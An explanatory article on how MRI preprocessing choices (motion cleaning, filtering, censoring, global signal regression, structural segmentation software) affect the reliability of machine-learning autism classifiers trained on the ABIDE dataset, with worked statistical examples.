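# MRI preprocessing and the reliability of machine-learning autism diagnosis

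## What an autism classifier takes from a brain scan

In MRI preprocessing, software corrects, cleans and aligns raw magnetic resonance images of the brain before anyone analyses them. Researchers have trained many machine-learning programs, called classifiers, to tell autistic from non-autistic people by their scans. A classifier usually works on numbers that other software has computed from the scan. Those numbers depend on the pipeline, which is the fixed sequence of processing steps, including the software, versions and settings used. Researchers can justify many different pipelines, and two of them can produce different numbers from the same scan and even lead to different labels. How much this matters for diagnosis depends first on what the label has to match.

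### How clinicians diagnose autism now

Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour and developmental history. Under the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, a person must meet every criterion for difficulty with social communication and at least two for restricted or repetitive behaviour. For children, the evidence comes mainly from caregivers' accounts and professionals' observations, according to the OECD chapter *Diagnosing autism in children and adolescents*. Two standard instruments for collecting this evidence are the ADI-R, a long interview with a parent, and the ADOS-2, a session in which a trained examiner scores the person's behaviour. No blood test or other medical test can diagnose autism, according to *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

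Guidelines leave MRI out of routine autism assessment. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, tells clinicians not to use neuroimaging routinely to diagnose autism in adults. The OECD has set out the guidelines for assessing children in nine countries, and none makes an MRI scan a standard step. France's guideline comes closest, as it includes medical imaging specialists among the people a team may consult on complex cases. Doctors scan some autistic children, usually to look for another condition, for instance when a child has seizures.

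Clinicians following these guidelines do not rely on MRI to diagnose autism, but *Automatic autism spectrum disorder detection using artificial intelligence methods with MRI neuroimaging* (Moridian, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2022), a review of 233 papers, states that clinicians rely on it for accurate diagnosis. The review is still a useful overview of what researchers have tried.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a device class for products that help diagnose autism in children, and its rules are written for devices that use behavioural evidence. Under the rule the agency published in the Federal Register (2022), a maker must test the device against a reference method of diagnosis, summarise how it works as "an interpretation of patient behavioral symptomology", and label it as unfit for stand-alone use. The first device in the class, made by Cognoa, uses caregivers' answers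 and videos of the child (Disability Scoop, *FDA Approves Device To Help Detect Autism*). The FDA cleared another, an eye-tracking test called EarliPoint Assessment, in March 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). The class does not seem to include any MRI-based devices.

The labels that train a scan classifier are clinicians' judgements of behaviour. An accuracy of 70 percent means that the classifier's output matched those judgements for 70 percent of people. This figure cannot be used to show that the classifier detected something the clinicians missed, and any inconsistency in the diagnoses limits how high it can be.

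### From scan to numbers

Classifiers mostly use two kinds of scan. Structural MRI gives a still image of brain anatomy, from which software measures the volumes of brain structures and the thickness of the cortex, the folded outer layer. Resting-state functional MRI (resting-state fMRI) gives a series of three-dimensional images, typically one every two or three seconds for several minutes, while the person lies in the scanner without a task. These images track changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells with a lag of a few seconds. Each voxel, a small cube of the image, has its own signal that varies over the session.

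Moridian and colleagues describe the usual steps in classifying a scan. Software preprocesses the scans and extracts measurements, called features. A further step may discard the less useful features, and a classification algorithm then learns a rule that uses the rest to label each scan "autistic" or "control". Deep-learning systems replace the steps after preprocessing with one network, which learns its own features.

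For resting-state scans the features usually come from an atlas, a map that divides the brain into regions (papers also call it a parcellation). Once the software has warped a person's brain to fit a common template, it averages the signals of all the voxels inside each region, which leaves one signal per region. It then computes functional connectivity: how closely the signals of two regions rise and fall together. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. For signals x and y, with values xₜ and yₜ at time t and averages x̄ and ȳ over the scan, it is

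r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² × Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²]

where each sum runs over all time points. The value is 1 when the signals move in perfect step, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one rises exactly as the other falls.

A correlation does not show why two signals move together. Suppose two regions have unrelated signals, each with a variance of 1, and a disturbance such as head movement adds the same fluctuation to both. If that fluctuation has a variance of 0.25, the expected correlation rises from 0 to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The measured correlation will therefore be roughly 0 if the preprocessing pipeline removes the disturbance and roughly 0.2 if it does not. If the disturbance is also more common in one group than in the other, a classifier can use it to separate them even when their brain activity does not differ.

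An atlas with 200 regions gives 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 different correlations per person, since each region pairs with 199 others and the order of a pair makes no difference. With 400 regions the count is 79,800. The largest studies of autism classification that use public data have about 1,000 people, so there are some 20 measurements for every person. Two things follow:

- If no correlation truly differed between autistic people and controls, a conventional significance test at the 5 percent level would still flag about 995 of the 19,900.
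- With more measurements than people, there is nearly always some weighted sum of the measurements that labels everyone in the training data correctly, even if someone has shuffled the labels at random beforehand.

A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence that the classifier can detect autism. A processing choice can slightly change thousands of correlations at once, so a classifier this flexible can easily fit quirks of the processing along with any effects of autism.

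### Where the scans come from

Most of this research draws on one public collection, the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE). *Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange I* (2012) documents the first part, which was released in August 2012 with data from 539 autistic people and 573 controls. Participants were aged 7 to 64, and half were under about 15. Seventeen sites contributed resting-state and structural scans that they had already collected for their own purposes, so there was no common protocol, and procedures differed widely. A later release, ABIDE Preprocessed, offers the same collection in processed form.

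| Site | Autistic people / controls | Ages | Instruction during the resting scan | Scans shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Institute of Technology | 19 / 19 | 17–56 | Eyes closed, stay awake | The cleaner of two scans where available; no exclusions for movement |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 14 / 13 | 19–40 | Eyes closed, room lights off; some may have slept | Everything, whatever the quality |
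| Kennedy Krieger Institute | 22 / 33 | 8–12 | Look at a crosshair | All but the most extreme cases of movement |

Kennedy Krieger also asked families to withhold stimulant medication on the day of the scan and the day before, while Carnegie Mellon did not ask anyone to stop medication. Differences like these create a site effect, a difference between scans that comes from where and how they were made. A classifier can use this effect to raise its accuracy. At Kennedy Krieger, 33 of the 55 children are controls, so a program that only recognised the site's scans and labelled them all "control" would be right for 60 percent of them.

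The basis for diagnosis also varies between sites. At the California site, a clinician classified people using the ADOS and the ADI-R, and the researchers admitted two participants who fell within one point of a cutoff on part of the ADI-R. The adults in Munich had a documented clinical diagnosis under a different manual, the World Health Organization's ICD-10, supported by the ADI-R.

A second collection followed in June 2016. ABIDE's *Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange II* (2016) lists 521 autistic people and 593 controls from 19 sites, aged 5 to 64, with fuller information about symptoms. It did not impose a common protocol either. In Rotterdam, for example, researchers confirmed children's diagnoses from general practitioners' records, while the Barrow Neurological Institute in Arizona used the ADOS-2 cutoff. Ten of the contributing institutions had also supplied data to the first collection,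 so the second may not be a fully independent test.

### What the scores mean

One study that Moridian and colleagues list used scans from ABIDE of 1,035 people, 505 of them autistic and 530 controls. Suppose that, in a sample of this size, a classifier correctly labels 350 of the autistic people and 375 of the controls. Its sensitivity, the share of autistic people it labels autistic, is 350/505, or 69 percent. Its specificity, the share of controls it labels as controls, is 375/530, or 71 percent. Its accuracy, the share of everyone it labels correctly, is 725/1,035, or 70 percent. As a baseline, a program that ignores the scans and labels everyone a control would have an accuracy of 530/1,035, or about 51 percent, and a sensitivity of zero.

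Most classifiers produce a score and then apply a cutoff, and moving the cutoff trades sensitivity against specificity. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a particular cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen autistic person scores higher than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means every autistic person scores above every control.

None of these numbers measures how likely a positive result is to be correct in practice, because ABIDE has nearly equal numbers of autistic and non-autistic participants and the general population does not. Moridian and colleagues cite a prevalence of one in 44 among eight-year-olds. At that rate, 100 of 4,400 children would be autistic. The classifier in the example would flag 69 of them, along with about 1,260 of the other 4,300, so only about 5 percent of the flagged children would be autistic. This share,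 called the positive predictive value, would be much higher in a specialist clinic, where far more of the referred children are autistic. The Federal Register rule requires developers to evaluate it alongside sensitivity and specificity.

Since a training score is worthless, researchers test classifiers on people who played no part in the training. The usual method is cross-validation: divide the sample into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test. The accuracy that comes out still carries sampling error. If p is the accuracy and n the number of people tested, its standard error is

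√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 70 percent accuracy with 1,035 people, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so a rough 95 percent interval runs from 67 to 73 percent. With 100 people, the standard error is 4.6 points and the interval runs from 61 to 79 percent. If anything, these intervals are too narrow for cross-validation, because the training sets overlap and the test results are not fully independent.

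The formula provides a quick check on published comparisons. The study of 1,035 people reached 72.0 percent accuracy. Another study listed by Moridian and colleagues, which used 468 people from ABIDE and a different atlas, reached 75.3 percent. The standard errors are 1.4 and 2.0 points, and if the samples were separate, the 3.3-point gap would have a standard error of about 2.4. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so these two results give no reason to prefer one atlas over the other. A third study, with 209 people, reported 96.8 percent. Sampling error cannot explain a lead that large. But the study also used different participants, a different atlas, pipeline and features, and we can't tell from the reported accuracies which of these caused the higher result, or whether the testing was sound.

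### Three questions about reliability

Papers use "reliable" for several properties that can come apart.

One test of reliability is whether rerunning an analysis with the same data, pipeline and classifier gives the same result. A different software version or random starting value can change the output. Passing this test is necessary but shows little, since a program can repeat the same mistake every time.

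Another test is to keep the people the same, change the processing, and see whether a different defensible pipeline leads to the same labels. Equal accuracy is weak evidence that it will. Two pipelines that each lead to 70 percent accuracy each get 30 percent of people wrong. If no one is mislabeled under both, the two pipelines lead to opposite labels for 60 percent of the sample, or 621 of 1,035 people. That might be tolerable in research on group averages, but for a person who wants a diagnosis, it would mean that the answer depended on which software the hospital had installed. The standard error above does not measure this disagreement, because it treats the pipeline as fixed and the people as the only source of chance variation.

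A classifier can give perfectly repeatable results that hold up under a different preprocessing pipeline and still fail at a hospital whose scanner, instructions or patients differ from those in the training data. Cross-validation within ABIDE tests this only in part. If the ten parts mix people from all 17 sites, nearly everyone tested comes from a site that is also in the training data, and the 1.4-point standard error covers only how the score would vary with more people from those same sites.

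## Cleaning a resting-state scan: the steps and the choices at each

The signals in a resting-state scan vary with blood oxygen, but also with heartbeat, breathing, slow drift in the scanner and even small head movements. Preprocessing has to remove these other effects and keep the brain activity. Researchers still disagree about the steps, largely because they have no independent record of that activity to check the result against. *Functional Preprocessing*, the Preprocessed Connectomes Project's documentation for the processed release of ABIDE, states that there is no consensus on the best methods, and the project ran four pipelines instead of picking one.

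### Timing and position

Most pipelines start by discarding the first few images. Tissue takes several seconds to settle into a steady response to the scanner's radio pulses, and until then the signal changes sharply across the whole brain. Keeping those images raises the correlations between voxels, because they all share the same steep start. The number dropped is partly habit. *Similar neural responses predict friendship* (2018), a brain-imaging study of social networks, dropped two. *Benchmarking confound regression strategies for the control of motion artifact* (Ciric, Wolf and colleagues, 2016), which compared 12 cleaning methods on 193 young adults, dropped four. Dropping more images than necessary loses a little data but avoids the visible slope that unsettled images leave at the start of the whole-brain average. Some scanners discard the unsettled images before saving the scan, so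 the pipeline doesn't need to drop any.

The scanner also builds each image slice by slice. If an image takes two seconds, the scanner records the last slice nearly two seconds after the first. If two regions have the same fluctuation, repeating every 20 seconds (0.05 cycles per second), and the scanner samples one region two seconds after the other, their measured correlation is cos(2π × 0.05 × 2), or 0.81, instead of 1. For a fluctuation that repeats every 50 seconds, the correlation is 0.97, so the delay hardly matters for the slowest signals.

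Slice-timing correction interpolates each slice's signal to a common moment, often the midpoint of the image's acquisition. But interpolation blends neighbouring images and can spread the effects of a sudden movement into clean ones. One of ABIDE's four pipelines omits the step. Many scanners collect the odd slices first and then the even ones, and if the settings list a different order, the software shifts the signals incorrectly. This error is the hardest to notice because the images still look normal.

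Realignment deals with head position. The software treats the head as a rigid object, finds the three shifts and three rotations that best match each image to a reference image, and moves the image back. These six numbers also yield the usual measure of movement, framewise displacement:

FDₜ = |Δx| + |Δy| + |Δz| + 50 × (|Δα| + |Δβ| + |Δγ|)

Each Δ is the change since the previous image, with shifts in millimetres and rotations in radians. The factor of 50 converts a rotation into the distance travelled by a point 50 mm from the centre of the head. For example, a shift of 0.1 mm and a nod of 0.1 degrees (0.00175 radians) give 0.1 + 50 × 0.00175, or 0.19 mm. Some papers use a root-mean-square version, which Ciric and colleagues note is about half as large. The same limit of 0.25 mm can therefore allow about twice as much movement in one paper as in another.

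Realigning the images does not remove every effect of head motion. If the head moves partway through an image, the slices no longer fit together. A head in a new position also sits differently in the magnetic field, which changes the brightness of its voxels. *Studying the Spatial Distribution of Physiological Effects on BOLD Signals* (2014) reports rings and half-rings of breathing-related signal around the edge of the brain, even after standard realignment, a pattern that fits a head bobbing and nodding slightly with each breath.

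### Fitting the noise and subtracting it

Nuisance regression is meant to remove what realignment leaves behind. Bright, Tench and Murphy (2017), in *Potential pitfalls when denoising resting state fMRI data using nuisance regression*, describe it as fitting a model of the noise to each signal and keeping what the model cannot explain. In symbols,

y = Xb + e

where y is one voxel's signal over T images, each column of X is the time course of a suspected source of noise, b holds the strength with which the voxel follows each column, and e is the remainder. In most uses of regression, b is the result and e is the error. Here the analyst discards Xb and keeps e as the cleaned signal. The least-squares solution, b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, makes e uncorrelated with every column of X. It does so whether or not the column contains only noise, so any brain activity that happens to follow a column goes too.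 Noise that no column describes stays in.

Each extra column also removes some of y's variance by chance. If y were purely random, k columns would remove about k/T of its variance, where T is the number of images. That number varies widely within ABIDE. *Uncertainty in fMRI Functional Networks of Autism Brain Imaging Data* (Kaveh, Magnani and Rohner, 2022) lists 77 images for the Oregon site and 315 for Carnegie Mellon. With 24 columns, a random signal would lose about 31 percent of its variance at Oregon and 8 percent at Carnegie Mellon. A pipeline with identical settings at every site can therefore add a site effect.

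The most thorough of the common motion models has 24 columns: the six position estimates, the change in each since the previous image, and the squares of all twelve. The changes help because a voxel's brightness depends partly on where the head was a moment earlier. The squares help because moving left and moving right can have the same effect on the signal, which a straight-line fit to position would miss.

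Other columns come from white matter and the fluid-filled ventricles, which should show little nerve-cell activity. Signal fluctuations there mostly reflect movement, scanner instability, heartbeat and breathing. A simple option is to average the signal in each and use the two averages as columns. CompCor, short for component-based correction, uses principal components instead. It finds the time course that explains the most variance across all the white-matter voxels, then the one that explains the most of what remains, and so on. It does the same for the fluid, and the top five components from each give ten columns. These components can pick up noise that an average can hide. For example, if a nod brightens voxels at the front of the brain and darkens voxels at the back, the two effects cancel in the average but form a strong component.

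With either method, the tissue masks must exclude grey matter, or the regression will subtract brain activity. Ciric and colleagues trimmed two voxels from the edge of the white matter mask and one from the cerebrospinal fluid mask, and found that trimming further often left no mask.

ICA-AROMA, another widely used method, splits the whole scan into components, each with a map and a time course. It labels a component as noise if, for example, it lies along the brain's edge or follows the head's movements, and then regresses out the noise components. The splitting involves some randomness, so the same scan and settings can give different measurements. Pavlovich, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *The efficacy of resting-state fMRI denoising pipelines for motion correction*, ran ICA-AROMA ten times on the same scans, and in one dataset the average correlation between people's movement and their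 connectivity ranged from 0.07 to 0.15 across the runs.

The standard way to check whether nuisance regression has failed is to correlate functional connectivity with mean framewise displacement across people, for each pair of regions. If the cleaning has worked, these correlations should cluster tightly around zero. However, a pipeline that destroyed all the signal would also pass this check, as Pavlovich and colleagues acknowledge. In autism research, zero may not even be the right target. If people with more severe symptoms both move more and have different connectivity, some correlation should remain even after perfect cleaning.

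### Filtering, before or after

Band-pass filtering keeps the slow fluctuations, usually those between 0.01 and 0.1 cycles per second. Anything slower is mostly scanner drift, and most of the useful signal lies below 0.1. *Replicability of Functional Brain Networks* (Fales, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which this band separated signal from noise better than two narrower bands, and another in which a similar filter made little difference to correlation-based results.

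Kaveh and colleagues cite evidence that filtering makes correlations more variable and produces more false connections. This happens because filtered signals change slowly, so neighbouring images carry nearly the same information. Five minutes of scanning at two seconds per image gives 150 images and can record frequencies up to 0.25 cycles per second. The filter keeps a band 0.09 cycles per second wide, which leaves the equivalent of about 54 independent images. The correlation between two unrelated random signals has a standard deviation of roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of independent images, so filtering raises it from 0.08 to 0.14. Real scans lose less because their signals already change slowly, but a significance test that still assumes 150 independent images will produce too many false positives.

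A filter also cannot remove fast noise that looks slow in the recording. A heart that beats 63 times a minute has a frequency of 1.05 cycles per second. If the scanner takes an image every two seconds, each image falls slightly later in the heart's cycle than the one before, so the heartbeat appears as a fluctuation of 0.05 cycles per second, in the middle of the band the filter keeps. Gotts, Saad and colleagues (2013), in *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons*, left out the filter for this reason. They instead used recordings of heartbeat and breathing, which accounted for about 10 to 20 percent of the variance in their scans. Many research groups do not record these signals.

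The order of filtering and regression matters because each step can undo part of the other. Write F for the filter, and suppose that an analyst filters the signal first and then regresses out unfiltered motion columns. The result is

e = Fy − Xb

The filtered signal Fy contains no fast fluctuations, but the noise estimate Xb does, so subtracting Xb puts fast noise back into the signal. *ENIGMA HALFpipe* (2022), which presents an analysis program, warns users about this problem when they combine ready-made noise columns with filtered data.

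Regressing first and filtering afterwards, as ABIDE's shared pipelines do, avoids that problem but can leave slow noise from motion behind, because the regression fits a single b to all frequencies. Suppose half of a motion column's variance is slow and half is fast, and the voxel follows the slow half with strength 1 and the fast half with strength 0.5. The fitted b is then 0.75. Filtering removes the fast half, but a quarter of the slow half's original amplitude remains.

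The remedy is to apply the same filter to the signal and to every column of X before fitting, as Ciric and colleagues did, or to add the unwanted frequencies to X as sine and cosine columns and fit everything together. A plot of signal strength by frequency shows whether the filter worked. Fales and colleagues used one to confirm that a supposedly filtered set of ABIDE data was not filtered.

### When one group moves more

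Cleaning usually removes only part of the motion noise. The remaining noise can affect diagnosis if one group moves more than the other. In the earlier example of two unrelated regions, each with a variance of 1, a shared disturbance with a variance of 0.25 produced a correlation of 0.20. Suppose that the remaining head motion adds a disturbance of this size in controls, but one with a variance of 0.5 in autistic people. The expected correlation in autistic people is then 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, so the groups appear to differ in connectivity when they differ only in head motion.

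Suppose that a good pipeline removes 80 percent of the motion variance in both groups. The correlations fall to 0.05/1.05 = 0.05 and 0.10/1.10 = 0.09, and the false difference shrinks from 0.13 to 0.04. If each group has 500 people and the person-to-person standard deviation is 0.2, the standard error of the difference is 0.013, so the remaining difference is still more than three standard errors. In a dataset as large as ABIDE, even small false differences are detectable, and a classifier can combine them over thousands of pairs.

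Real motion tends to strengthen correlations between nearby regions and weaken those between distant ones. *Accounting for motion in resting-state fMRI* (Nebel, Lidstone and colleagues, 2022) points out that a long-standing hypothesis about autism predicts the same pattern, with too many short-range connections and too few long-range ones. Anyone who found this pattern in poorly cleaned scans could easily mistake the effect of motion for support for the hypothesis.

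Autistic people tend to move more in the scanner, as He, Byrge and Kennedy note in *Non-replication of functional connectivity differences in ASD* (2019). Nebel and colleagues studied this movement at the Kennedy Krieger Institute in children aged 8 to 13 without an intellectual disability. Children with more severe autistic symptoms, more inattention or hyperactivity, or poorer motor control moved more, and older children moved less. The institute had previously shared scans from 266 of these children with ABIDE, so the problem is relevant to classifiers trained on that collection.

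### Removing images, and removing people

Because regression leaves some effects of motion behind, many pipelines also discard the worst images, which is called censoring or scrubbing. The software flags every image whose framewise displacement exceeds a limit. It then either deletes the flagged images or adds a column to X for each one, with a 1 at that moment and 0 everywhere else. This column fits its image perfectly, so the cleaned signal at that moment is zero and the image has no influence on the rest of the fit. Despiking is a milder option that smooths over outlying values voxel by voxel.

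The evidence for strict limits is weaker than their popularity suggests. Pavlovich and colleagues tried 14 pipelines on three datasets of healthy people, and censoring at 0.3 mm barely changed the link between movement and connectivity. Tan, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Excessive censoring degrades individual-specific cortical parcellations and personalized TMS targets*, used the cleanest hour or more of each participant's many hours of scans as a reference for that person's brain networks, then tested how well shorter simulated sessions recovered it. A lenient limit of 0.5 mm worked better than a strict one of 0.08 mm at every level of motion. The gain was about as large as that from lengthening the scan from 20 to 40 minutes under the strict limit.

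Tan and colleagues studied how accurately a scan measures an individual healthy adult. A strict motion limit can make each person's measurements noisier but still make a comparison between groups fairer, because it removes more images from the group that moves more. A diagnostic classifier must be accurate for individuals and also protected against differences in motion between groups, and no single limit is best for both. Censoring also leaves restless people with fewer images, which makes their correlations noisier, and a flexible classifier could learn to detect that noise.

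If too few images remain, researchers exclude the person. Nebel and colleagues applied two common rules to 485 children with complete records. The lenient rule required five minutes of continuous data after removing images with more than 3 mm or 3 degrees of movement. The strict rule required a mean framewise displacement of at most 0.2 mm and five minutes of images with displacement below 0.25 mm. The lenient rule excluded 28.5 percent of the autistic children and 16.1 percent of the controls, while the strict rule excluded 81.0 percent and 60.1 percent, respectively.

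| Rule | Autistic children left | Controls left | Accuracy of labelling everyone "control" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exclusions | 137 | 348 | 72% |
| Lenient | 98 | 292 | 75% |
| Strict | 26 | 139 | 84% |

The last column follows from the counts. Stricter exclusion raises the accuracy of a program that ignores the scans, so accuracies from samples with different motion limits can be compared only if each is reported with its own baseline.

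Exclusion also changes the make-up of the groups. The autistic children who passed the lenient rule tended to be older than those who failed, with milder social difficulties, better motor control and higher measured intelligence. The differences were small, but the same traits correlated with functional connectivity, so excluding the children who failed can change the group's average connectivity.

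Nebel and colleagues propose treating the lost scans as missing data. Their method gives more weight to usable scans from children who resemble the excluded ones, and predicts connectivity for the excluded children from their age, symptoms and other traits. With a tolerance of 20 percent false findings, it flagged 25 of 153 connections as different between the groups, against 8 for the usual analysis, though the true number is unknown. The method works only if the recorded traits capture everything that links motion to connectivity. It corrects group averages, so it does not help diagnose an excluded child. A scan-based test that applied the strict rule would have returned no result for four in five of these autistic children.

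Motion does not explain every reported difference. *Atypical functional connectome hierarchy in autism* (2019) repeated its group comparison with framewise displacement as a control variable, then repeated it using only the stillest half of its autistic participants and controls who moved equally little. Neither analysis found a noticeable effect of motion. *Imbalance of Functional Connectivity and Temporal Entropy in Resting-State Networks* (2018), a classification study, excluded people with displacement above 0.3 mm in more than 10 percent of their images, which left mean displacements of 0.065 mm in the autistic group and 0.064 mm in the controls. Such matching makes motion a much less likely explanation for a classifier's success. But groups with equal averages can still move differently, for example with a few jerks in one and a constant tremor in the other, and samples chosen for stillness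 probably over-represent the milder cases that Nebel and colleagues describe.

### Fitting the brain to the atlas

Registration aligns each person's scan to a common template so that the same atlas can be used for everyone. The software usually starts by matching the blurry functional images to the same person's structural scan, using either overall shape and brightness or the boundary between grey and white matter. It then warps the structural scan to the template, with a simple stretch and rotation followed by a flexible deformation. Programs differ mainly in the deformation, and each of ABIDE's four pipelines uses a different one. Every resampling blurs the image, so well-designed pipelines combine all the movements and warps and apply them in one step.

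Poor registration assigns voxels to the wrong region. If a fifth of the voxels labelled as region A belong to its neighbour B, and the two regions have uncorrelated signals of equal variance, the measured signal for A is 0.8A + 0.2B. Its correlation with B is 0.2/√(0.8² + 0.2²), or 0.24, although the true correlation is 0. Researchers usually check registration by laying the template's outline over each person's warped brain and looking for gaps. This catches large errors, such as an upside-down brain, more reliably than a region that is 3 mm off.

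Smoothing replaces each voxel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. This suppresses noise that differs from voxel to voxel and reduces the effect of small registration errors. A typical setting is 6 mm, the full width of the weighting curve at half its peak, so in an image with 3 mm voxels each immediate neighbour counts half as much as the centre. Smoothing also leaks signal between adjacent regions, which raises short-range correlations in much the same way as motion does. Smoothing too early can mix grey-matter signal into the white-matter and fluid regressors, so Gotts and colleagues extracted theirs from unsmoothed images. Smoothing brings little benefit to classifiers that average over whole atlas regions, because averaging a few hundred voxels already cancels most of the voxel-level noise.

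### The dispute over the global signal

No cleaning step has caused more argument than global signal regression, which adds the average signal of the whole brain to the columns of X. Part of the argument is about algebra. Take M regions with signals y₁ to y_M, each centred on zero, and let the global signal g be their average. Regression gives each region a cleaned signal

eᵢ = yᵢ − bᵢg, with bᵢ = Σₜ g yᵢ / Σₜ g²

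The average of the yᵢ is g, so the average of the bᵢ is Σₜ g² / Σₜ g² = 1. Adding up the cleaned signals at any moment therefore gives Mg − Mg = 0. If they sum to zero at every moment, the covariances of any one region with all the regions, itself included, must also sum to zero:

var(eᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) = 0

A region's variance is positive, so its covariances with the other regions must add up to a negative number. Every region therefore ends up with at least one negative covariance, even if no two regions were negatively correlated beforehand. With 200 regions of equal variance, the average correlation has to be −1/199, or about −0.005. The algebra doesn't determine which pairs turn negative.

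Defenders of global signal regression argue that much of the global signal is noise. Head motion, heart rate and breathing affect the signal across the whole brain, and other methods often leave these effects in. In the comparison by Pavlovich and colleagues, no pipeline was best on every measure, but the link between movement and connectivity weakened most when a pipeline included global signal regression or a related method that removes brain-wide fluctuations. Combined with a version of component removal trained on hand-labelled scans, global signal regression also slightly improved the prediction of people's scores on behavioural tests. It did not reliably remove the distance pattern, in which motion strengthens short connections relative to long ones, and in one dataset it made that pattern worse.

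Xifra-Porxas, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Global signal regression reduces connectivity patterns related to physiological signals*, tested more directly whether the step removes brain activity. They recorded the brain's electrical activity, heart rate and breathing while 11 healthy volunteers lay in the scanner. Heart rate and breathing explained more of the global signal than electrical activity did. Global signal regression reduced the connectivity patterns that came from heart rate and breathing but preserved those that followed two common brain rhythms, alpha and beta. This is good evidence for the defenders, although the sample was small and the comparison was biased towards heart rate and breathing, because the researchers fitted their model of those effects to each scan's global signal but used a standard response curve for electrical activity.

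Other evidence suggests that the global signal is partly neural. *Functional Connectivity of the Brain Across Rodents and Humans* (2022), a review, describes recordings from monkeys in which electrical activity at a single site rose and fell with the average signal of the whole cortex. *Widespread Autonomic Physiological Coupling Across the Brain-Body Axis* (2024) links the global signal to arousal, or general alertness. The signal's spatial pattern persisted when experimenters suppressed changes in carbon dioxide, so breathing-driven changes in that gas cannot fully explain it. If arousal drives part of the global signal, the signal will differ between people who doze in the scanner and people who are anxious. It may also differ between ABIDE's sites, which gave different instructions about keeping the eyes open. Whether to treat the arousal-related part as noise depends on the research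 question.

For autism research, the most serious objection to global signal regression concerns group comparisons. Gotts and colleagues give a formula for the correlations after the regression, and an example with three regions illustrates its effect. In group A, all three regions are uncorrelated. Group B is the same except that regions 1 and 2 correlate at 0.5.

| Pair of regions | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
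| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.14 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.65 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.65 |

One true difference now appears as three, two of them in the opposite direction. The distortion is extreme because there are only three regions, and the effect on any one pair is weaker when there are hundreds.

Gotts and colleagues then looked for the same effect in scans of 31 autistic people and 29 controls. Under three pipelines without global signal regression, average connectivity was slightly higher in the controls, and the pipelines ranked the region pairs almost identically. Global signal regression removed the overall difference, changed the ranking so that it shared only about half its variance with the others, and produced more pairs with higher connectivity in the autistic group. The group differences also no longer matched the locations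 where connectivity correlated with symptoms. *Voxel-Wise Motion Artifacts in Population-Level Whole-Brain Connectivity Analysis of Resting-State fMRI* (2014) reports a very different pattern of autism–control differences after global signal regression, even with a correction for group differences in movement.

These comparisons show that the choice matters, but because they use real scans, they cannot show which result is right. Gotts and colleagues judged the results against their preferred pipeline, and a defender of global signal regression could reply that the other pipelines left in noise that differed between the groups. Murphy and Fox each co-wrote a 2009 paper that contradicted the other's. In *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (2017), they agree that the step is neither right nor wrong in itself, and that it needs particular care when groups differ in noise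 or network structure. Autistic people and controls may well differ in both.

A common compromise is to run the analysis with and without global signal regression. If a classifier performs equally well both ways, the regression is unlikely to explain its accuracy. A difference in accuracy is harder to interpret. If accuracy is lower with the regression, the classifier may have been relying on motion or on a real difference in arousal. If accuracy is lower without it, the regression may have revealed a real difference or created a false one, and Murphy and Fox caution against assuming that the difference is false.

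## Measuring brain structure: how results differ between software packages

A structural scan is a single image, so researchers don't have to filter a time series or decide whether to remove the global signal. They typically run one software package with its default settings and use the thicknesses and volumes it produces. The main choice is which package to run, and that choice can affect the measurements more than whether the person is autistic.

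### From one image to a thickness or a volume

The usual input is a T1-weighted image, in which white matter looks light, grey matter darker and the fluid around the brain almost black. The voxels are typically about 1 mm wide and the cortex is roughly 2.5 mm thick, so shifting a boundary by a quarter of a voxel changes the measured thickness by about a tenth.

Most packages begin with bias correction. A scanner picks up more signal from some parts of the head than from others, so the same tissue can vary in brightness across the image. The software estimates this smooth variation and removes it. It then strips away the skull and sorts the remaining voxels into grey matter, white matter and fluid. A voxel on a boundary can contain two tissues, so many programs give it a fraction or probability for each instead of a single label, and add these up to get each tissue's volume.

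Packages differ in the evidence they use to classify a voxel. Katuwal, Baum and colleagues (2016) compared three packages in *Inter-Method Discrepancies in Brain Volume Estimation May Drive Inconsistent Findings in Autism*. SPM uses the voxel's brightness and a map of where each tissue usually lies, FSL uses brightness and the neighbouring voxels, and FreeSurfer uses all three. In deep brain structures, SPM generally gave voxels a grey-matter value above 0.8, while FSL gave them 0.3 to 0.6. Ten millilitres of this tissue would therefore count as more than 8 ml of grey matter in SPM but only 3 to 6 ml in FSL.

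The packages even calculate total intracranial volume, the space inside the skull, differently. SPM adds up its estimates of grey matter, white matter and fluid. FSL and FreeSurfer calculate how much they must enlarge the head to fit a template, then divide the template's volume by that factor. FSL's template has a volume of 1.848 litres, so a head whose volume must be enlarged 1.2 times is estimated at 1.54 litres. FSL and FreeSurfer also use different templates, and FSL uses both the skull and the brain to guide the fit, while FreeSurfer uses only the brain.

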